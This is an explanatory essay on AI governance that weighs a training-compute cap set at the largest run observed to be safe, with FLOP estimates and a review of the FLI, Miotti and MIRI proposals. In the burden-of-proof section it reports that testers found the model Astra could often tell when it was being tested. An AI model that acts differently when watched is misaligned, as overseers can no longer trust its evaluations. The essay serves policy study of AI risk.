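# Setting a training-compute cap at the largest AI training runs observed to be safe

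## Training compute and what a cap on it limits

A training-compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Most proposals for such a cap come from people who think that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous model. One way to set a cap without knowing that number is to use the size of the largest training run whose model has so far shown no catastrophic capability. Supporters argue that there is no evidence of safety above that scale.

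A catastrophic capability is an AI ability that could contribute decisively to mass-casualty harm or to loss of human control over AI. One example is guiding a person without specialist training through making a biological or chemical weapon. Another is doing AI research without human researchers, because a system that could do this might produce stronger successors faster than people could examine them. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a note by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on its own draft treaty, discusses both and concludes that the leading models may already be close to some catastrophic capabilities.

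### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Developers start with more or less random parameters and feed the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

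Training a model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these floating-point operations, or FLOP, that go into training the model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A cap on training compute limits the total number of operations, so a developer with slow chips can also exceed it by training for longer.

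Developers use compute on a model at three stages. Pre-training is the main run described above, on a large body of general data. Post-training is everything developers do to the parameters afterwards. In Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it covers teaching the model to follow instructions, matching its answers to human preferences and improving particular skills such as coding. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' questions or carry out tasks for them.

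For a long time, pre-training used far more compute than post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), an unusually full account from the Chinese company DeepSeek, divides the model's 2.788 million chip-hours of training into 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, under 0.2% of the total.

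### Estimating the number of operations

A simple formula gives the compute of a pre-training run to a fair approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula omits some smaller computations, such as those that relate distant parts of a text to each other.

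Many recent models need one refinement. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for any given token, and N then stands for the active ones, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that applies the formula to a range of open models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation is

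6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using the full 671 billion parameters by mistake would give a result eighteen times too high. As a rough check, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP spread over 2.664 million chip-hours is about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, which is comfortably within what the hardware can do.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, is a simpler case because all of its 405 billion parameters are active for every token. Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula yields 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports the same figure, but it may well have used the same formula, so the agreement is a weaker test than it looks.

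Inference takes less compute per token than training, roughly 2 × N operations, because the model's weights are not updated. DeepSeek-V3 would have to process about 44 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. A popular model can reach that total, and a cap on training compute does not limit the compute used for inference.

What C should include is disputed. An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act counts the compute of all activities meant to improve a model before release, including post-training and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training, and that post-training usually adds about 1% to the compute. They also note that many firms may modify the same model, and each would have to measure the compute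 again.

The second of these reasons is weaker than it was. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training until about September 2024, when new methods for training models to reason step by step made it worthwhile to use far more in post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, a pace it does not expect to last much beyond a year. A cap that counted only pre-training would leave a growing part of training unregulated, so MIRI proposes a separate, lower limit for post-training.

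Compute is harder to account for when a developer uses a large model to write the training text for a small one. It is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total, and Epoch AI leaves the question open. DeepSeek-V3 is a mild example, since DeepSeek transferred some reasoning ability into it from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1.

### How large the known runs are

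The amounts of training compute relevant to a cap span more than three orders of magnitude. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is at the low end. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it with 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. For most later models, the developers have not published the inputs to the formula, so the usual source is Epoch AI, whose table of models above 10^25 FLOP labels each estimate with a confidence level.

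| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 × N × D from DeepSeek's figures |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from hardware and training time; "low-precision" |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Stated by Meta |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, by comparison with other models; "speculative" |
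| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, from the developer's public statements |

Total training compute rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Several of these figures are uncertain. Where a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of more than four for DeepSeek-V2. The Grok 4 figure comes from a different method, but Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant. It estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and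 cost about $490 million.

Less is publicly known about training compute in 2026. In September 2026 a summary of findings from Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. For November and early December 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of the then-leading closed models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on office tasks, along with several studies of chips and data centres, but no estimate of the compute used to train either model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025 alone, so developers seem unlikely to have stopped building bigger models. Some runs have probably used more compute than Grok 4's, and outsiders cannot tell how much more. A government that wanted to set a cap at the scale of a recent closed model would need the developer's records to set the number.

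### Why regulators count compute

A regulator would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI argues that by then it may be impossible to contain. Both the developer and the authorities can know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance and plans carefully for a run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

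Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run uses. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips in one or a few data centres, and the companies that rent out these chips can see how many a customer uses and for how long without looking at the model or its data. Bigger runs are easier to spot. MIRI calculates that sixteen H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, whereas a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would be hard to hide. Because large runs are expensive, a high cap does not affect universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million on 2024 assumptions, although the price of computation halves roughly every two years.

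A cap on training compute matters because compute affects what models can do, through the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A developer who keeps the same methods but cuts the compute will therefore generally get a weaker model. But risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", describe a chain from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk, in which each link is imprecise.

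The table shows that training compute tracks capability only loosely. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of the compute of GPT-4, yet DeepSeek reports that it performs comparably to GPT-4o, a stronger successor to GPT-4. This was possible because methods and data had improved in the meantime. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 is still better on many tasks because of heavier post-training. Compute is a good guide to which models are more capable when they come from the same period and use the same methods, but a rather poor one otherwise.

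### Caps and reporting thresholds

Most laws that mention training compute don't prohibit anything based on it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the system against intruders. A developer that meets these requirements may train and sell the model. In the United States, an October 2023 executive order set a reporting requirement at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

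By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act requires the developers of such models to give authorities information and take precautions. A cap of 10^25 FLOP, had it been in force from the start, would have prohibited developers from training these models beyond that level. MIRI's draft treaty uses both approaches. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP and, in a range below that, requires developers to get prior approval and accept monitoring.

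Even a strict cap applies to each training run separately, so a developer may carry out any number of smaller runs, including the experiments that use much of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A training cap also doesn't cover inference, and it may not cover existing models. MIRI, for example, would let people keep using models trained above its limit before the treaty took effect.

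Whether compute is a good enough measure depends largely on the policy it is used for. Heim and Koessler hold that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the obligations attached to it should be. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, then base most safety measures on the results. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. On this view, compute alone is too crude a measure to justify an outright ban.

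Supporters of a cap can grant that compute is a crude measure and still reply that closer study comes too late, because it requires the model that the cap is meant to prevent. That reply seems right, but the level of a cap matters far more than the level of a reporting threshold. A reporting threshold that is too low causes some needless testing and paperwork. A cap that is too low deprives the world of useful, harmless models, and one that is too high permits the run that produces a dangerous model. MIRI acknowledges both problems and admits that nobody knows how high is too high.

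## The argument for a ceiling at the largest run observed to be safe

An anchored cap limits training compute to C*, the amount used in the reference run. The reference run is the largest training run whose model people consider to have been observed to be safe, meaning that tests and use have so far revealed no catastrophic capability.

Few people defend or attack this exact rule in print. The argument for it has to come from short remarks and from neighbouring proposals. Written out, it has four premises:

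1. Nobody knows at what amount of training compute catastrophic capability begins.
2. A cap should rest on evidence, and only models that developers have already trained supply it.
3. Models trained with up to C* have been observed to be safe.
4. What held for those models holds for other runs of the same size, now and later.

Therefore the cap should be C*.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. MIRI accepts it, and guesses about how much compute would be enough for an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, vary enormously. One commenter on MIRI's note thinks that 10^20 FLOP might be enough. A single H100 chip could perform that much computation in 27 hours, and it is about five million times less than the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

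There may be no single safe level of compute to find. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train a model and what safeguards they add. On that view, two runs of equal size can differ greatly in danger. According to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Diario TI news report on the essay, he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute.

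### Two conclusions of different strength

The premises support a cap no higher than C*, but justifying a cap of exactly C* requires additional premises.

The conclusion that the cap should be no higher than C* is fairly robust, because it requires only that nobody knows where danger begins and that larger runs should not go ahead without evidence that they are safe. Mistakes about the reference run do not justify a higher cap. If its model turns out to have a dangerous ability that everyone missed, or if later developers get more dangerous models out of the same compute, the right cap is below C*. A critic who wants a higher cap has to find evidence about runs that nobody has made, or argue that such runs should go ahead without it.

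"Exactly C*" also needs a reason not to go lower. A cap at a tenth of C* rests on evidence too, and usually on more of it, since more developers have trained models at that scale. Suppose that K is the cap, B(K) is the value of everything developers may train under it, P(K) is the estimated probability that some permitted run leads to a catastrophe, and H is the harm a catastrophe would do. The best cap is the K that maximises

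B(K) − P(K) × H.

Raising the cap slightly is worthwhile as long as the added benefit exceeds the added expected harm. C* is the best cap if that is true just below C* and false just above it. Supporters can argue that this is plausible because the estimated risk should climb faster above the size of the reference run, where nobody has observed a model. If it climbs much faster, C* is the best cap under a wide range of views about benefits and harms. If it climbs only slightly faster, the best cap will usually lie somewhere else. The size of the reference run reflects what one developer was willing to spend, and it would be a coincidence if the added harm began to exceed the added benefit at that size.

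MIRI believes that the leading models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but it does not conclude that the cap should be set at their level. It hopes that the unacceptable level of capability lies above them, but because it does not know how far above, it recommends a cap far below the largest existing runs. MIRI also points out that the right cap depends on what the cap is for. Someone worried about job losses, for example, might want a cap so low that nobody ever trains a model better than the existing ones.

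### The case for the anchor

The main attraction of an anchored cap is that it needs less forecasting. To permit a run ten times larger than any before it, a regulator has to predict what the resulting model could do, whereas at C* the regulator can examine an existing model. Some prediction is still necessary. MIRI describes its limit of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this amount, with the methods available before the treaty, is too little to train a superintelligence. A cap at C* is a similar gamble at a higher compute limit.

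Negotiators might also find C* easier to agree on than any other number. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. Each puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. If it expects restraint, rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh anything it could gain. Mutual rushing and mutual restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each country expects of the other. A conspicuous place to stop, such as the largest run so far, could help them form the same expectation.

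The closest thing to an explicit defence of the anchor is a comment on the LessWrong post *0.2 OOMs/year target*. The post proposes limiting the growth of training runs to 58% a year, and compares this with the 2°C climate target, which gave governments a clear and measurable goal. GPT-4 had already exceeded the proposed schedule, which would not allow a run of its size until 2029. The commenter replied that the ceiling has to be set at the level developers have already reached, because otherwise everyone who had not built a GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status for years, and far fewer would sign. This is an argument about adoption, and it does not establish that C* is safe.

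Setting the cap at the largest existing run also creates a bad incentive. If negotiators announce that they will base C* on the largest run as of the day of signing, every developer has a reason to finish a bigger one before then. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing a date in the past, but they would then have to defend that date to any developer that has finished a larger run since.

A cap at this level would also let people keep the AI they already use. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while everyone kept using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that today's models alone could still transform science and medicine. Two recent proposals would stop AI development near the same point by other means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests halting improvements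 in the most capable models as a stopgap. The government could enforce the halt by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group propose replacing chips that can train frontier models with chips that can only run approved ones.

But MIRI's much lower cap also preserves current uses, because it exempts existing models, so this benefit is not a reason to prefer C*. Unlike MIRI's cap, C* also allows developers to train new models at the present scale. They could replace old models with ones trained on newer data, and latecomers could catch up with the leaders.

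### How much risk another run adds

A cap has to be judged by the risk it permits beyond what already exists, and supporters can argue that a second run at C* adds little. If a model of that scale is already in wide use, anyone who wants to misuse one can use the existing one, so a second model of equal ability gives them little they lacked. Loss of control also looks less likely, because a developer who repeats a run that went well can copy its precautions.

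This argument works best when the reference model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are published so that anyone can run and modify it. If the reference model is closed, its developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. A second developer who publishes the parameters of an equally capable model permanently gives up these controls, so the second run adds a risk that the first did not.

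Small risks also add up over many runs. If each run at C* had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 10% over a hundred runs and about 63% over a thousand. More developers will be able to afford such runs. Training Grok 4 cost roughly $490 million by the estimate quoted earlier, and if the price of computation keeps halving every two years, the same number of operations will cost about $15 million ten years later.

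There is also little evidence at C* itself. Because the reference run is the largest of its kind, often only one model or a handful exists at that scale. If half of all such runs produced a dangerous model, the first would still be harmless half of the time. More runs at lower levels add only limited evidence. Even if the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI had counted were independent draws and none was dangerous, that record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of dangerous models of up to about 9%.

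Supporters can fairly object that training runs, unlike draws from an urn, use similar methods and data, so people can learn something about the next model by studying the last one well. But this defence relies on premise 4, and its strength depends on how similar the runs are.

### Evidence about runs that nobody has made

Premise 2 seems too strict because it counts only existing models as evidence. Scaling laws, forecasts of test scores, and trends in tests of dangerous abilities are also evidence about larger runs.

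In its simplest form a scaling law is

L = a × C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and researchers fit the constants a and b to a series of smaller runs. If b were 0.05, for instance, ten times as much compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Developers use relationships of this kind to predict the loss of a large model before they pay for it.

MIRI, citing the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, explains that such a prediction does not show where danger begins, because nobody can tell from an 11% improvement in predicting text whether a model has gained a catastrophic capability. A forecaster therefore has to connect loss to real abilities. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) attempt this using indistinguishability. They reason that if nobody can tell a model's text from an expert's, the model can presumably do the expert's written work.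 The other approach uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores. A forecaster can show that loss correlates with benchmark scores, or skip loss and relate the scores directly to compute, as MIRI reports that Pimpale and colleagues did in 2025.

MIRI calls matching a benchmark to real-world ability notoriously difficult. For example, a model that answers virology questions well may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. The forecaster also needs to know the score at which models become dangerous. Without knowing whether that score lies between 60% and 75%, even a perfect prediction that a tenfold larger run will raise a model's score from one to the other can't be used to set a cap.

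Even if researchers solved all of this, a scaling law would still describe only what happens when a developer adds compute while keeping the algorithms and the quality of the data fixed. Both are improving fast, so a curve fitted to last year's methods will be wrong for next year's. MIRI accepts that models will become more capable as developers use more compute, but denies that anyone can turn this into a precise forecast for the whole field. It adds that solid predictions might be possible if a halt had stopped progress in algorithms and data. The conditions for choosing a cap well would therefore arise only after a cap and strict limits on research were already in force, which is a good reason to treat any initial number as provisional.

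Dangerous-capability tests measure something closer to the ability in question, so trends in their results avoid one of these steps. Researchers can give the same hacking or biology tasks to successive models and plot the results against training compute. But successive models also differ in their data, algorithms and post-training, so the plot does not isolate the effect of compute. MIRI warns that results from existing evaluations often do not carry over well to real conditions, and that testers may fail to bring out what a model can do.

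MIRI's reasoning about the location of the danger point seems right, but a forecast too vague to give a threshold can still show that one level is riskier than another. Pistillo and colleagues, for example, expect more capable models to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones. Premise 2 is more defensible if it claims only that trained models supply the direct evidence of safety. That version still supports a cap no higher than C*, but it also allows forecasts to justify a lower one.

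The point about fixed methods also counts against the anchor. A model observed at C* was made with the methods of its time, and a developer who trains at C* three years later will use different ones.

### Whether a rising trend counts against C*

Dangerous AI abilities appear to be increasing. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to admit they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests.

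If dangerous abilities grow with scale, the largest model that lacks them is also the one closest to acquiring them. An anchored cap is therefore set at the level with the smallest margin of safety among all those observed to be safe. This small margin would be harmless if runs of C* operations always produced roughly the same abilities.

The margin shrinks if developers learn to get more from the same compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and it expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. On those figures, by the time a cap set at today's C* took effect, it would allow models as capable as those that now require three to nine times C*. A rising trend is thus evidence against a cap right at the frontier. The strength of that evidence depends on how quickly methods improve and on how far the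 reference model is below the dangerous level, which cannot be inferred from the trend alone.

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison supports stopping at the current scale, but MIRI wants a cap well below the runs that developers have already made. The shrinking margin is a better reason for that lower cap than uncertainty about where the danger lies. Gloor (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. He argues that algorithmic progress would continue even under perfect limits on compute, so nobody can stay one step away from a transformative system indefinitely. Anyone who wants more time for safety research therefore has to slow down somewhat earlier.

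### The burden of proof above C*

Nobody has direct evidence about runs larger than C*, so whether developers may train them depends on who bears the burden of proof. If regulators must show that larger runs are dangerous, developers may keep scaling until someone finds a danger. If the burden falls on developers instead, they have to stop at C* until they can show that larger runs are safe.

When tests are inconclusive, a rule that requires proof of danger would allow a model's release, while a rule that requires proof of safety would prevent it. According to Rodriguez, the people who tested Astra found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

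Miotti (2025), of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Taking control* that developers should bear the burden of showing that their models are safe. He objects that responsible scaling policies, voluntary plans under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as it makes them larger, presume a model safe until an auditor finds otherwise. In other high-risk industries, the operator has to provide what he calls affirmative evidence of safety, meaning positive grounds for thinking that the risk is acceptably low. He considers this even more necessary when the risk is extinction, because a regulator who waits until the danger is real will act too late. Auditors' tests would also need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and abilities, which do not exist.

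Miotti suggests that a developer might have to show, for example, that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Carlsmith similarly thinks that a company whose mistakes could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those in nuclear power or commercial flight, and should not proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear standards.

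Critics of this rule can cite Miotti's own admission that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If no developer can meet the requirement, it amounts to a ban with no end date. It may also prolong the ignorance that justifies it, because some evidence about larger models comes only from training them. Gloor, who favours early limits, concedes that access to GPT-3 probably helped safety research a good deal.

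A ban has drawbacks beyond the loss of useful models. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power and cede ground to authoritarian states. Diario TI reports that Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, also because authoritarian states could gain ground. A ban also faces a practical objection. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Miotti's view with that of the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger before taking a step as drastic as pausing development. Righetti wants tests that would convince them, such as a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

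A series of good outcomes is weak support for taking a risk that can go wrong only once. This weakens another objection to an anchored cap, that if adopted in 2020 it would have stopped training at the scale of GPT-3 and prohibited many models that caused no catastrophe. Each record run went beyond the evidence available at the time. AI Futures Project argues that risk assessments have to be forward-looking because checking afterwards does not work when a single failure is irreversible. Gloor argues that slowing down too early might still turn out fine, whereas slowing down too late cannot be undone.

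A regulator could set a maximum level of risk, rather than demanding certainty or demanding nothing. AI Futures Project offers 1% existential risk per company per month as an example and admits that this is enormously high. It notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times that rate per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. The group thinks even the 1% limit might be extremely difficult to meet once AI systems were improving rapidly.

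An anchored cap changes the burden of proof at C*. Up to C*, it treats the absence of demonstrated danger as sufficient, while above C* it demands evidence of safety. The reference model would itself fail Miotti's standard, because nobody can supply affirmative evidence of its safety either. If regulators instead had to prove danger, nothing would prevent a run of twice C*. Supporters can defend the change of standard by pointing out that the reference model already exists, people have experience with it, and another model like it adds little risk. That defence works only if the next run at C* produces a model like the first.

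## Where published proposals have set the ceiling

The compute caps in published proposals range from 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4, to 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. Few of the proposals justify the number by citing a model that has turned out to be safe.

### Two calls from March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules.

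"Pause Giant AI Experiments" comes closest of the well-known proposals to an anchored cap, because its limit is a named model, GPT-4, which was then the most capable on the market. But the letter gives no FLOP figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed one for GPT-4. "More powerful" may also mean more capable, so a developer with better methods could break the pause with less compute than GPT-4 used. DeepSeek did something similar in 2024 with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

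The signatories set the limit at GPT-4 because that was how far the leading developer had got. They did not argue that GPT-4 was safe. They argued that developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that nobody had that confidence. Their reason for choosing GPT-4 may be enough for a six-month pause, since a badly chosen level does limited damage in so short a time, but a permanent cap needs a better reason.

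Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* the same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years as training algorithms became more efficient, but he named no starting level. An anchored cap would not fall in this way, because C* is the size of a past run and stays the same when methods improve.

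### Miotti's limit of 10^24 FLOP

Pistillo and colleagues cite *Taking control* as a paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil dated October 31, 2023. It recommends a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". The comparison is loose because ChatGPT ran on more than one model by then. The cap is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 1/21 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

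Miotti supports the number by arguing that human-level AI might be close. He cites a 1998 extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers to match the human brain in the 2020s. He also cites GPT-4's score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and forecasts by Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic that human-level AI could be a few years away. He adds that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. These points favour a low cap, but they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well. He also appears to have swapped low and high in this passage, since he warns that a threshold set too low could let someone build human-level AI and that one set too high would delay safe work.

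Elsewhere in the paper, Miotti describes the leading systems of the day as "not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks". He therefore accepts something close to premise 3 of the argument for an anchored cap, that the existing models were safe in the sense that mattered to him. He still proposes setting the cap at about a twentieth of the compute used in the largest run. Only a single international research body, which he calls MAGIC, could exceed it.

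*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same limit as treaty text. States would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and meet at least once a year to review both limits. Miotti expects the limits to fall, because better algorithms and new prompting techniques will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. An international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

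Miotti's ban covers developing, possessing and using systems above the limit, with no exception for models that already exist. Taken literally, it would have made GPT-4 illegal. He also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now train large models mostly with shorter, less precise numbers. Negotiators would have to change that definition for the cap to cover modern runs.

### MIRI's limit and its reasons

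MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed proposal in November 2025. It consists of a full draft treaty, in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and the note on thresholds discussed in the previous sections. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

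MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it, obtain approval and accept monitoring, and the authorities could pause the run. Smaller runs would not face these requirements. MIRI chose 10^22 as the lower limit so that hobbyists would not cross it by mistake. The treaty would allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

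MIRI judges that the leading models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but its limit is one five-hundredth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, the largest known run when the draft appeared. The limit is much closer to the compute used for cheaper models. MIRI estimates about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A developer could therefore use a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's compute, or a fifth of gpt-oss-120B's, without breaking the treaty, at a cost of around a million dollars.

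MIRI's main reasons for its ceiling are that nobody knows where danger begins and that existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. It is especially worried about AI that can do AI research, and OpenAI has said it plans to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Such a system would also undermine the treaty's restriction on research into better algorithms, because inspectors would find it harder to verify compliance if many people had AI systems that could do the research for them.

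Another reason is the expected delay of one to two years before the treaty takes effect. If training efficiency triples each year, as MIRI assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model as capable as one that needed 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both within this range. So when the cap takes effect, it would permit new models about as good as the strong open-weight models of 2025, even though it looks far below existing models. MIRI thinks efficiency has recently improved faster than this, which would make the permitted models even better.

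The same rate gives a rough estimate of the low cap's margin. Threefold annual gains compound to a factor of 500 in about 5.7 years. If research continued freely, developers would therefore need until about 2031 to achieve with 10^24 FLOP what required Grok 4's compute in 2025. If one or two of those years passed before the treaty took effect, roughly four to five would remain. A cap at C* has no such margin, because any improvement in methods would let a run of that size produce a more capable model than the reference model.

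MIRI would restrict research. In monitored runs, inspectors would probably allow only algorithms that existed before the treaty and treat later ones as violations. Freezing the methods this way would help make premise 4 true, that what held for the reference model holds for other runs of the same size. Even with the freeze, MIRI does not trust the premise enough to put the cap at the frontier. A proposal for an anchored cap without limits on research depends on the premise just as much but does nothing to secure it.

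Even so, MIRI calls 10^24 FLOP a gamble. Nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that illegal research after the treaty starts will not make that much compute enough to train a superintelligence. MIRI describes the numbers as its best current guess, is willing to change them, and wants negotiators to examine them at much greater length.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their cap the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and some paths to authoritarian abuse would open. They accept this because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. In terms of the previous section's formula, the cap is low mostly because they assign an enormous harm H to a catastrophe. MIRI does not estimate how much the probability P(K) rises between 10^24 FLOP and the frontier. A reader who thinks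 the next hundredfold of compute adds almost no risk has little reason to accept this particular cap, although the uncertainty MIRI describes makes such confidence hard to defend.

### A limit above every known run

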